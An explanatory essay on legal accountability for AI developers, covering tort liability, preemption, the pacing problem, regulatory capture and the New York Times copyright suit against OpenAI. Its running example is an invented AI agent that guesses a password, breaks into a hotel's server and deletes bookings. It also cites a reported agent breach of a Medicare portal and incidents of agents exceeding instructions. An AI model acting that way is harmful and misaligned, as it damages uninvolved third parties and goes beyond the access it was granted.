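# Legal accountability gaps as AI developers gain influence over lawmaking and enforcement

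## How the law holds AI developers to account

Legal accountability for artificial intelligence consists of the rules and procedures that hold people and companies responsible for harm involving the AI systems they build, sell or use. Most of these rules predate AI: judges and legislatures wrote them to deal with careless drivers, defective machines and dishonest sellers. Courts now apply them to chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision). A smaller number of newer statutes deal specifically with AI. Lawyers disagree about whether the old and new rules together are enough, especially for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Critics argue that legal institutions move too slowly and that developers use the delay to shape the rules they will later face.

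### Five steps from a rule to a remedy

Take an invented case. A travel company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier developer's model, to collect hotel prices. The agent guesses a password, enters the booking server of a small hotel and deletes its reservations. The hotel has never dealt with the travel company or the developer. (The example is not far-fetched: an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal in 2026.)

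Five conditions must hold for anyone to answer for the lost reservations. A rule must cover the conduct, someone must detect the breach, someone must attribute it to a person or company, a victim or an authority must act, and a remedy must follow. If any of these conditions fails, there is an accountability gap, meaning that AI has caused harm or broken a rule and nobody can in practice make a person or company answer for it.

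The hotel will probably look for its rule in tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or selling a defective product, for which the injured person can sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff in a negligence case must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

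The hotel's negligence claim may fail because of the type of injury. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue, so much depends on whether a judge treats the deleted bookings as damaged property or lost revenue. Under products liability, the hotel would not have to prove carelessness, but it would have to show that a commercial seller sold a defective product, and a judge may doubt that online access to an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, a description that fits the hotel break-in fairly well.

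It can be hard to detect that an AI system caused a harm. The hotel can see that its reservations have vanished, but it may be unable to tell that an AI agent deleted them, because the travel company and the developer hold the records that would show this. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, even though society relies heavily on them to find those risks.

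Scholars have worried most about attribution. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the hotel cannot sue it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a "responsibility gap" in tort law, which treats AI systems as objects that cannot bear liability, however autonomously they act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) blames missing infrastructure, arguing that the harm an agent does will not be traceable to a clearly identifiable person unless some technical system ties each agent to a legal principal in real time. This is a serious obstacle for the hotel, which may have only an internet address to go on.

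This obstacle has more to do with evidence than with legal doctrine, though. The same paper rejects the excuse that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. It cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which the House of Lords let a boy recover damages for burns after a workmen's paraffin lamp exploded in a way no one had expected. Published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible damage, so a company that deploys one ought to know the risk.

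Lawmakers and tribunals have started to reject the defence that an AI system acted on its own. Under California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil case on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the statute is narrow, since defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and it creates no liability without fault. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where the airline tried to avoid blame for what the chatbot on its website had told a customer by treating the chatbot as a legal entity of its own. Courts can also hold both the user of an agent and its developer liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that tort law has long had ways of spreading liability, including joint and several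 liability, which lets the injured party collect its whole loss from either one if both were at fault.

Criminal law fits less well, because many serious offences require intent. If nobody at the travel company or the developer meant the agent to break in, a prosecutor has no obvious defendant. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a new law imposing strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, on users for commonly known risks and on developers for systemic ones. Existing tort doctrines look adequate for naming a defendant, provided the hotel can get the evidence.

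Someone must then take legal action. The hotel can sue for negligence itself, but whether it can sue under a statute depends on the statute. Some statutes create a private right of action, which lets private parties as well as officials sue over a breach. Others let only officials enforce them, so the hotel can only complain to a public office that has many other complaints to handle. Even if the hotel has the right to sue, expert witnesses on machine learning may cost more than it earns from a season's bookings.

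The usual remedy is compensatory damages, a payment meant to put the victim back where it was before the harm, and courts can add punitive damages for egregious conduct. But damages are worth little when the defendant cannot pay. A start-up whose AI agent wiped ten thousand booking servers would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the owners. Courts can also order a defendant to stop, and a preliminary injunction stops conduct, or the enforcement of a law, while the case is undecided. Companies also use these injunctions against governments. In July 2026, Mealey's (2026), a legal news service, reported that Elon Musk's xAI had asked a federal court to suspend a new Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in images.

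### Rules before release and liability after harm

Tort, contract, criminal and consumer-protection law mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Under contract law, the travel company could sue the developer for breaking a promise, within any limits set by the developer's terms, but the hotel could not, because it signed no contract. Consumer-protection law would apply if the developer had advertised the agent as safe while knowing that it guessed passwords.

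Other rules apply before release. A government can require a licence, an independent audit or the disclosure of test results, and a developer that skips the requirement breaks the law even if its system never harms anyone. An auditor might have caught the password-guessing in a test environment. Such rules also help with detection, because victims have less to uncover themselves when developers must keep and disclose records.

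*AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for an advocacy group, sorts the liability options for AI agents into three. The "stick" is ordinary tort liability. The "carrot" gives developers immunity from lawsuits in exchange for audits and disclosures. The "net" is a fund that pays victims quickly, regardless of fault. The net would suit the hotel best, but on its own it would do little to make the developer more careful, because payment would no longer depend on anyone's conduct.

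Ramakrishnan calls the American rules that apply before release "anemic". Their weakness leaves frontier AI largely to tort law, which covers new technology without a new statute. He defends negligence as the most flexible part of tort law. He also wants a malfunction doctrine, borrowed from products liability. It would let a plaintiff like the hotel reach a jury by showing that the model did something closely analogous to a crime, with no further proof of what the developer did wrong. Yet he concludes that liability after harm is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, because it punishes the developer that looks hardest for faults in its own model and records what it finds.

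### Who makes and enforces the rules

In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. State legislatures and Congress can change it by statute, and they can also pass laws specific to AI. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* counts 1,080 AI-related bills introduced across the country in 2025, most of which did not pass. Federal agencies enforce federal statutes. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

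Each state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who sues companies in the state's name, typically under consumer-protection statutes. Some AI laws give the attorney general the sole power to enforce them. If the travel company's agent had damaged hundreds of small businesses in one state, the attorney general could bring a case that no single hotel could afford.

Federal law can remove these state powers through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer that it does. A federal statute can displace all state law on a subject or leave some of it in force. A preemption clause may therefore decide whether the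 hotel has a claim at all. *Preemption*, a page by the National Association of Attorneys General, ranks preemption among the most important issues that state attorneys general's offices litigate.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt them. A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to write its own law to a common standard. The AI Act leans toward rules that apply before release. Before selling a system the Act classes as high-risk, its provider must manage risks, meet data-quality requirements and show that the system conforms to the Act, through either its own assessment or an outside body's. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other systems. Tort, contract and criminal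 law remain largely national, so a hotel in Lisbon and a hotel in Warsaw could face different rules of proof after the same break-in.

### Four delays and the pacing problem

Legal lag is the time between a new kind of conduct and a binding rule, judgment or penalty that addresses it. It combines four delays that people often run together:

- noticing a problem, which for a regulator may take dozens of reports like the hotel's before a pattern appears;
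- making a rule;
- deciding a case;
- enforcing the result, through appeals, grace periods and defendants who pay late or never.

The delays can be very long. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that a large share of chemicals cause cancer in animals at high enough doses, but Congress did not revise the rule until 1996. When a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged monopoly in 2001, it noted that the conduct at issue was six years old and that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

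Each delay can be reduced in a different way. Duties to report incidents help officials notice them. A preliminary injunction limits the damage while a court decides the case, and courts can grant one fast. Wilf-Townsend (2026) notes in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that a federal judge quickly blocked the Defense Department from labelling the developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But he thinks courts are generally too slow for AI and that delay is already shaping outcomes.

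The pacing problem is the claim that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation", as the law professor Gary Marchant put it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). Its standard statement is in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), where Marchant described two parts of the problem: legal frameworks assume a static world, and legal institutions have become slower as agencies must do more analysis and legislatures deadlock. He saw two possible responses, slowing the technology or speeding up the law, and thought history made the first highly unlikely.

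The AI Act fell behind the technology while it was still a draft. Tekla Emborg notes in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users within two months of its release, and negotiators still disagreed about such models in the last weeks of talks. Emborg favours wider use of delegated acts, which let the Commission amend non-essential parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. This would mean some loss of democratic control, though the Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act or revoke the Commission's power to adopt them.

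Marchant's case rests mainly on episodes and expert opinion, and it is easily overstated. The law is slow partly by design, since judges follow precedent to keep it predictable. Courts can also apply existing law without waiting for a new statute. Researchers who examined 559 US federal court opinions involving AI found that courts have primarily done so, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. The pacing problem is therefore most serious where older rules do not cover the conduct, or apply only after the harm is beyond repair.

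### Regulatory capture and ordinary lobbying

Slowness and industry influence are both suspected causes of accountability gaps. Industry influence is usually called regulatory capture when it steers rules or their enforcement toward the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He listed four things industries want from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, controls on substitute products, and price-fixing.

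Part of Stigler's evidence came from truck weight limits in the early 1930s. States where railways made shorter hauls, and so competed more directly with trucks, set stricter limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that a public-spirited legislature could have produced the same pattern, because hauls were longer in sparsely populated states, where heavy trucks endangered fewer people. They add that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and that the deregulation of airlines and trucking within a decade or so was hard to reconcile with his thesis.

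Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define regulation as captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this test, anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They should also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Evidence that the industry had a motive, or that it benefited, is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real cases, but they think careless accusations are the more common error.

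They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still gains something from the regulation, while under strong capture it would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. They describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, whereas Stigler mostly feared rules that shut out competitors. Their examples include federal banking agencies that preempted state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s.

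Suppose that after the hotel's loss, a legislature considers a bill requiring every AI agent to carry a traceable identifier, and developers lobby successfully against it. If they persuaded legislators with sound evidence that the identifiers would not work, that is ordinary lobbying, and the public may be better off. A critic who calls it capture would have to show that the bill served the public, that the developers' campaign helped defeat it, and that the episode was part of a repeated pattern.

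Useful industry participation is hard to separate from capture in AI policy because officials need what the companies know. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) regard some participation as inevitable and desirable for that reason. The same dependence can lead to information capture, in which an industry gains influence because officials rely on it for expertise and data or cannot keep up with the volume of its submissions. Most of the policy experts they interviewed did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before any US state had enacted a broad AI statute for developers to contest.

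## Why slow law and industry influence may reinforce each other

Slow law and industry influence could each leave the hotel without a remedy. A stronger claim is that they reinforce each other, because while rules are missing, developers gain the means to delay them further. The argument has four premises.

1. AI spreads faster than legislators, regulators and judges can produce binding rules for it.
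2. During the delay, developers gain wealth and expertise, and customers and governments come to depend on them.
3. Wealth, expertise and dependence give developers influence over the rules and their enforcement.
4. Developers use this influence to lengthen the delay.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument, that economic power can influence policy and regulation, which can then generate more economic power. Nobody has to plan this cycle. A developer takes part in it by selling a useful product, answering regulators' questions and defending itself in court.

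A feedback loop can level off. Suppose a rule would normally take two years, and each year of delay gives developers enough influence to add six months. The first two years add a third, that year adds six months, those six months add three more months, and so on, until the total settles at four years. If each year of delay added another full year, the rule would never take effect. Someone could therefore accept all four premises and still think the effect is too weak to worry about.

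### Why waiting makes control harder

Adoption speed is the easiest part of the argument to document. According to Verfassungsblog, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Instagram took two and a half years and Facebook four and a half. But user counts are a poor measure of harm, because many early users may have typed a question or two and left.

The British historian of science David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why a delay is hard to make up. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences well enough to know what to control. By the time the bad consequences are plain, the technology is so much part of the economy and society that "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted by the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). Even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would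 face the first half of this "Collingridge dilemma", because it would not know what to put in the law. The blog nonetheless treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem.

The second half supports the second premise. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct efforts to control it. The travel company in the hotel example may have dismissed the staff who checked prices by hand. Its customers expect the lower fares, and the developer's investors expect the revenue. Judges can also be reluctant to upset practices that many people rely on.

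Yet Collingridge's dilemma has proved less disabling than it sounds. Regulators did clean up cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Estimated annual deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the worst case of the dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it among the better-managed risks, because a small number of competent organisations run the reactors and almost everyone accepts strict controls. The article adds that late regulation succeeds only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

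It groups AI with synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which are harder to regulate because they are loosely defined and their risks depend on how people use them. This description fits the thousands of companies that deploy AI agents. Frontier developers are more like nuclear reactor operators, since there are few enough that a regulator could visit them all, although that kind of supervision soon stops working for a model whose weights anyone can download.

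### What delay costs the public and saves the developer

When use is growing quickly, a longer legal lag does disproportionate damage. Suppose people use an AI agent at a rate of one unit a year when the problem first appears, and the rate doubles every year. The use that accumulates over a lag of *L* years, before any rule binds, is the integral of 2^*t* from 0 to *L*:

exposure = (2^*L* − 1) / ln 2

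A two-year lag produces 4.3 units of exposure and a four-year lag produces 21.6, about five times as much. More than half of the four-year total falls in the final year, so even a slightly shorter lag would reduce exposure considerably.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If use grows by 50% a year, the four-year lag gives 3.25 times the exposure of the two-year lag, but only twice as much if use is flat. Exposure is also different from injury, since a developer that halved the rate of accidents per use every year would cancel out the growth. If the agent is mostly useful, its benefits grow at the same rate as its use, so a bad rule would do more damage if it arrived early than if it arrived late.

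Delay makes a future penalty cheaper for the developer. A developer with a 50% chance of having to pay $100 million faces an expected cost of $50 million. If it could earn 15% a year by investing the money in its own business, an expected payment of that size due in *t* years has a present value of $50 × e^(−0.15*t*) million, or about $43 million if it is due in one year and $24 million if it is due in five. A $30 million safety measure that removed the risk would be worth its cost to the developer in the first case but not in the second.

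Courts can offset the advantage of waiting. If the judgment carried interest at 9% a year, compounded continuously, the five-year figure would rise to $37 million, and interest at 15% would remove the advantage. Punitive damages could also offset it, since an award of $182 million due in five years has the same present value as $100 million due in one.

The calculation also assumes a fixed bill. A developer that had to pay for everyone injured during the delay would face a much larger one, because with use doubling yearly, total exposure over five years is 31 times the first year's. Delay would then cost the developer far more than it saved, unless it expected to go bankrupt first or to get the law changed. If five years of lobbying cut the chance of paying from 50% to 30%, the original $50 million would count as only $14 million. Delay therefore saves the most when the developer can also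 influence the law, as the feedback argument requires.

### How developers turn delay into influence

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why a small industry can beat a large public when a rule's costs fall on a few firms and its benefits are spread across many people. For example, a rule might cost each of five developers $200 million and save each of 100 million people $20. It would save $2 billion and cost $1 billion, so it is worth having. But each developer has reason to spend tens of millions fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon for $20, especially since they would get the money whether or not they helped.

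Engstrom (2013) contrasts this structural account with newer theories of "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to think like the industry they supervise. Neither theory requires a delay. Olson's imbalance exists from the day a bill is introduced, but delay gives developers time to grow, and a developer with ten times the revenue has much more to protect and more to spend on protecting it. The other side can also be concentrated. A screenwriters' union, for example, has lawyers and a great deal at stake in AI policy.

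Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, showed how an industry can use its expertise to dominate a US federal rule without winning over any officials. An agency must consider everything that people submit about a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit how long or technical submissions can be, whereas appeal courts restrict page counts and even type size. Companies can therefore send comments, memos and petitions in bulk, backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Groups that represent the public lack the resources to read it all and struggle to explain the details to donors, so they drop out, sometimes halfway through, and the agency is left with a record written mostly by industry.

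Wagner calls the underlying fault "filter failure". She argues that information capture can occur even when officials are determined to resist it and companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Her main examples are pollution and toxics rules, but a rule on AI agents would also involve a technical subject, a diffuse public, and companies that hold most of the data.

The first large test on AI gives the theory little support, at least in its simplest form. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantive public comments from 40 federal dockets, the files where agencies collect responses to proposed rules and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited about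 eight times as many research articles as businesses did. The researchers concluded that comments alone are probably not a means of information capture.

This is useful evidence against the idea that companies bury regulators in science, but it leaves much of Wagner's mechanism untested. Holding comment length constant removes part of the volume she was worried about, and counting citations does not measure how hard a comment is to follow. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues point out that companies can also influence policy through the media, lobbying and congressional testimony.

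Dependence is the third source of influence, and it runs in both directions. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) discusses research on Ireland and Hungary, which both built their economies around foreign investors. Irish governments of every party had to consider what Silicon Valley companies wanted, but those companies also needed Ireland's tax policy and its support in Brussels. Hungary courted German carmakers while imposing heavy taxes on foreign banks. A government's dependence therefore protects the particular companies it cannot do without. An agency that could switch from one AI developer's model to another's in a weekend would give neither developer much influence over it.

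The fourth premise is the weakest, because influence does not always produce delay. A developer may lobby for a long grace period or call for more research, and Tran and colleagues suspect that industry calls for "evidence-based policymaking" are partly a way to put off regulation. But a developer may also want a weak rule quickly, to settle the matter or to head off a stricter one. Wagner notes that overworked officials can be relieved when industry drafts a regulation for them, because they can finish the rule sooner. The legal lag would then be short, but the accountability gap could remain as wide as before. The feedback argument is more plausible if its last premise covers weak rules as well as late ones.

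### When governments depend on developers

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the worry to a future in which AI does most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need people to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in armies and obey the law without constant coercion. If AI systems met much of this need, governments would have less reason to care what people wanted, even if elections continued.

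Three kinds of dependence bear on accountability:

- **Revenue.** The model here is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar income and so needs little from its taxpayers. A treasury that drew most of its income from AI profits would have a similar relationship with whoever earned them.
- **Tools.** AI can process information around the clock and apply policies more consistently than human officials, so governments will be tempted to hand it their administrative work, and reviewing that work may require yet more AI.
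- **Legal drafting.** Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

A government in this position would find it awkward to fine the developer that supplied all three, and alarming to suspend its service. This point extends the paper's argument. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned that people in general will lose influence to AI systems, and the companies' political power is one of several ways that could happen.

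*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) explains how officials might lose control of legal drafting while keeping every formal power. It compares this to Ming China, where the emperor approved documents with a vermilion brush but others wrote the drafts. A modern official who wrongly overrides an AI system takes all the blame, while one who follows it can point to its reputation or its opacity, so signing the draft is the safe choice for the official's career. This seems right about incentives in many offices. But it would make it harder to hold developers accountable only if the drafts favoured them, which would have to be shown case by case.

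*Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, argues that legislatures should pass such taxes before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates its comparison with oil states by wrongly claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf governments have spent heavily on their citizens, which suggests that a state can be generous to people while giving them little say. The tax would also have a drawback, because a government would lose revenue whenever it restricted AI use.

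Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse, and leave out that people notice what is happening, organise and push back. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America, which made AI an issue in its 2023 strike. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He therefore considers a single global slide into dependence unlikely.

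The reply identifies a real weakness in the long-run argument, though the older examples are not very reassuring. Jedlička himself says that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think AI surveillance could let governments predict unrest and shut it down early. Neither side has much evidence about an economy that does not exist yet. The long-run argument is best treated as a reason to watch how dependent governments become. The cases that follow concern developers whose customers, employees and regulators are still mostly human.

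### Objections to the argument

#### Existing law may already cover the conduct

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that tort, contract, fraud and consumer protection law predate AI and apply to what people do regardless of the tool they use. His best example is the "dark pattern", a website design that tricks users, such as a countdown timer for a sale that never ends. Legislators have written new statutes against dark patterns, but the Federal Trade Commission Act already banned deceptive commercial practices, which include fake timers.

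On this view, the time needed to make a rule is often zero, and the survey of federal court opinions mentioned earlier supports it. This considerably narrows the first premise but does not refute it, because a rule that covers the conduct still has to be enforced. The hotel's difficulties are mainly in getting evidence, paying experts and persuading a judge that lost bookings count as the right kind of injury, and the resulting delays help a defendant as much as a missing statute would.

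#### Early rules can be wrong and hard to undo

Collingridge's dilemma also supports the case for waiting. If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, a legislature that acts early is guessing. Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to plan for a whole society is scattered among its members, much of it unspoken, so no central authority can collect it. Dickinson points out that after at least a century of interest, experts still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, and asks how legislators could do better with generative AI.

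Mistakes matter more because they are hard to correct. US agencies must now go through so many procedures to change a rule that they often don't try, a condition lawyers call ossification. A statute can be even harder to repeal. An early rule based on a guess may therefore become a permanent obligation.

This is a strong argument against detailed early rules about how AI systems must be built, but a weaker one against rules that produce knowledge or that expire. A duty to report serious incidents does not require a legislature to foresee anything, and it shortens the period of ignorance that makes waiting attractive. If a statute lapses after three years unless renewed, the people who want to keep it have to act, rather than the people who want to repeal it. Waiting also relies on a guess that the harm in the meantime will be small or reversible.

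#### Rules can themselves invite capture

If companies have the money and expertise to shape rules, demanding more rules may give them more power. Dickinson combines Olson's imbalance with Stigler's theory of regulation and concludes that technology companies will probably write the laws meant to restrain them. Officials who lack expertise will ask the companies for it, and the companies will recommend standards that match what they already do. The charge that AI safety rules protect established developers from newcomers is a version of this argument. Long reports in *AI v. the Law* that some people welcome the law's slowness because companies can't capture regulation that doesn't exist.

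Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative that would have given Californians strong privacy rights. State legislators feared that voters would approve it and hurriedly passed their own law, relying partly on language and guidance from lobbyists. The act had vague definitions and exceptions that suited the industry, and large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

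The episode shows how influence can weaken a law, and it counts against the fourth premise as worded, because here the industry had influence over a law passed in haste. But it does not show that California would have been better off without a rule. Voters were about to adopt a stronger one, and the lobbying took place in the legislature, which replaced that rule with its own. General law is also open to lobbying, and an industry that can win immunity from it does not need to capture a regulator. Dickinson criticises Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, for giving online companies a protection that offline ones lack.

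#### AI may speed up courts and agencies

AI may speed up the law, contrary to the first premise, which assumes that the law will stay slow while everything else accelerates. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let governments analyse huge amounts of data and put new regulations into effect almost instantly. An agency with a good model could read ten thousand comments in a day, which would relieve the overload Wagner describes, and a small hotel might get a competent first draft of its lawsuit for a few dollars.

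AI can shorten the legal lag where the time goes into reading, drafting and searching records. It can do much less about a divided legislature, a defendant's right to appeal or a grace period written into a statute. Lobbyists can also use AI to produce ten times as many submissions. And if the agency's model comes from a company it regulates, faster enforcement makes the agency more dependent on that company, which reduces the legal lag but increases industry influence.

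#### Public attention weakens business influence

The strongest objection to the feedback argument comes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. Its central finding, as Culpepper put it in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Companies do well on issues that few voters follow, where politicians defer to company expertise. Once an issue is in the news, politicians start to worry about voters instead.

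Other evidence supports this. American Affairs describes a study by Mark A. Smith of well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side. Swiss voters also approved initiatives on immigration and executive pay that business had united to oppose.

If this holds for AI, the loop limits itself. Longer delays allow more harm, which attracts attention, and that attention reduces the industry influence causing the delays. Delay and influence would then rise together for a while and fall after a scandal.

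Culpepper acknowledges that this brake has limits. The public has a finite attention span and can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. Voters also need news they trust, and trust in the media has been falling. AI as a whole now gets a lot of public attention, but the definition of a "developer" in section 4 of a bill gets little, as does whether an attorney general's office gets money for two more investigators. A company could lose the public fight over whether to have a law and still win most of the fights over its contents. Public attention also tends to come after an injury, when the interests Collingridge described have already had time to build up.

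### Evidence for and against each premise

All four premises can be tested against particular cases, though some of the evidence is hard to get.

| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads faster than rules form | Harmful use grows large before any binding rule, judgment or penalty reaches it | Courts or regulators deal with the conduct under existing law while it is still uncommon |
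| Delay builds wealth, expertise and dependence | Agencies and customers find it costly to replace a developer, and more so each year | Competitors cut into profits, customers switch easily, and agencies hire their own experts |
| These give developers influence | Rules or enforcement move toward developers' requests after they spend money or supply expertise, without a good public reason | Well-funded developers lose, or officials change course because of sound evidence from several sources |
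| Influence lengthens the delay | Records show that developers sought a postponement and that it would probably not have happened without them | Deadlock, staff shortages or unfinished technical standards explain the delay, or developers pushed for quicker rules |

The last row requires the most evidence. Developers often ask for delays that legislators were going to grant anyway, so a lobbying letter followed by a postponement is weak evidence that lobbying caused the delay. A better test would compare two rules of similar difficulty before the same legislature in the same year, only one of which was expensive for developers. If both were late, slow law alone could explain it. If only the expensive one was late, and developers had worked to delay it, the case for the fourth premise would be much stronger.

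## Copyright lawsuits over training data

Federal district judges serve for life, so developers cannot win them over with campaign money. If delay sways these judges, it is probably because of how much people build while a case is pending. The copyright suits over training data are a good place to look for this effect, because they are among the oldest suits against generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music) and an industry has grown while they have been pending.

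Developers copy enormous amounts of text to train a language model, often without permission. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) identifies the central issue as whether this infringes copyright or counts as fair use under Section 107 of the US Copyright Act. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. The AI cases depend mostly on purpose and market effect. Developers call training "transformative" because a model learns from articles instead of republishing them, while publishers reply that the resulting product competes with theirs.

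Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, counts copyright in training data among the questions that were already fairly obvious when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Two earlier cases had given lawyers warning. In 2015, after ten years of litigation, the federal appeals court for New York held that Google could scan millions of books without permission to make them searchable. In 2020, Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used its material to train a legal search engine.

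### New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Fifteen months later Judge Sidney Stein let the newspaper's main copyright claims go ahead and dismissed some others, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen similar suits, including one by the Authors Guild, in Stein's court in Manhattan.

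Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, has taken up much of the time since then. The publishers demanded 20 million user conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI resisted on privacy grounds, appealed to Stein, and then complied with the order to produce them, as it recounts in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the same order covered parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president.

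By May 2026 the case had over 1,300 docket entries, the numbered filings and orders in the court's record. Wilf-Townsend describes the first months of the year as running from entry 1,082, a request for certain outputs of Microsoft's Copilot, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. The pace also hurt the plaintiffs. Whitford (2026) reports in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* that in August Stein refused to let the newspapers allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models, because they had failed to justify changing their theory so late.

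On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. According to the trade site PPC Land, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. These figures could both be right, because OpenAI was counting the system's output and the publishers were counting the articles put into it. The publishers also object to ChatGPT fetching articles to answer users' questions, a separate use that Stein could rule unlawful even if he approved the training.

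Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). By then the combined docket had passed 2,400 entries. In mid-November, almost three years after the Times sued, Stein had still not ruled on fair use. *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (Axios, 2026) had reported in September that a decision was likely within months and that any trial would take place in 2027. The losing side would probably appeal.

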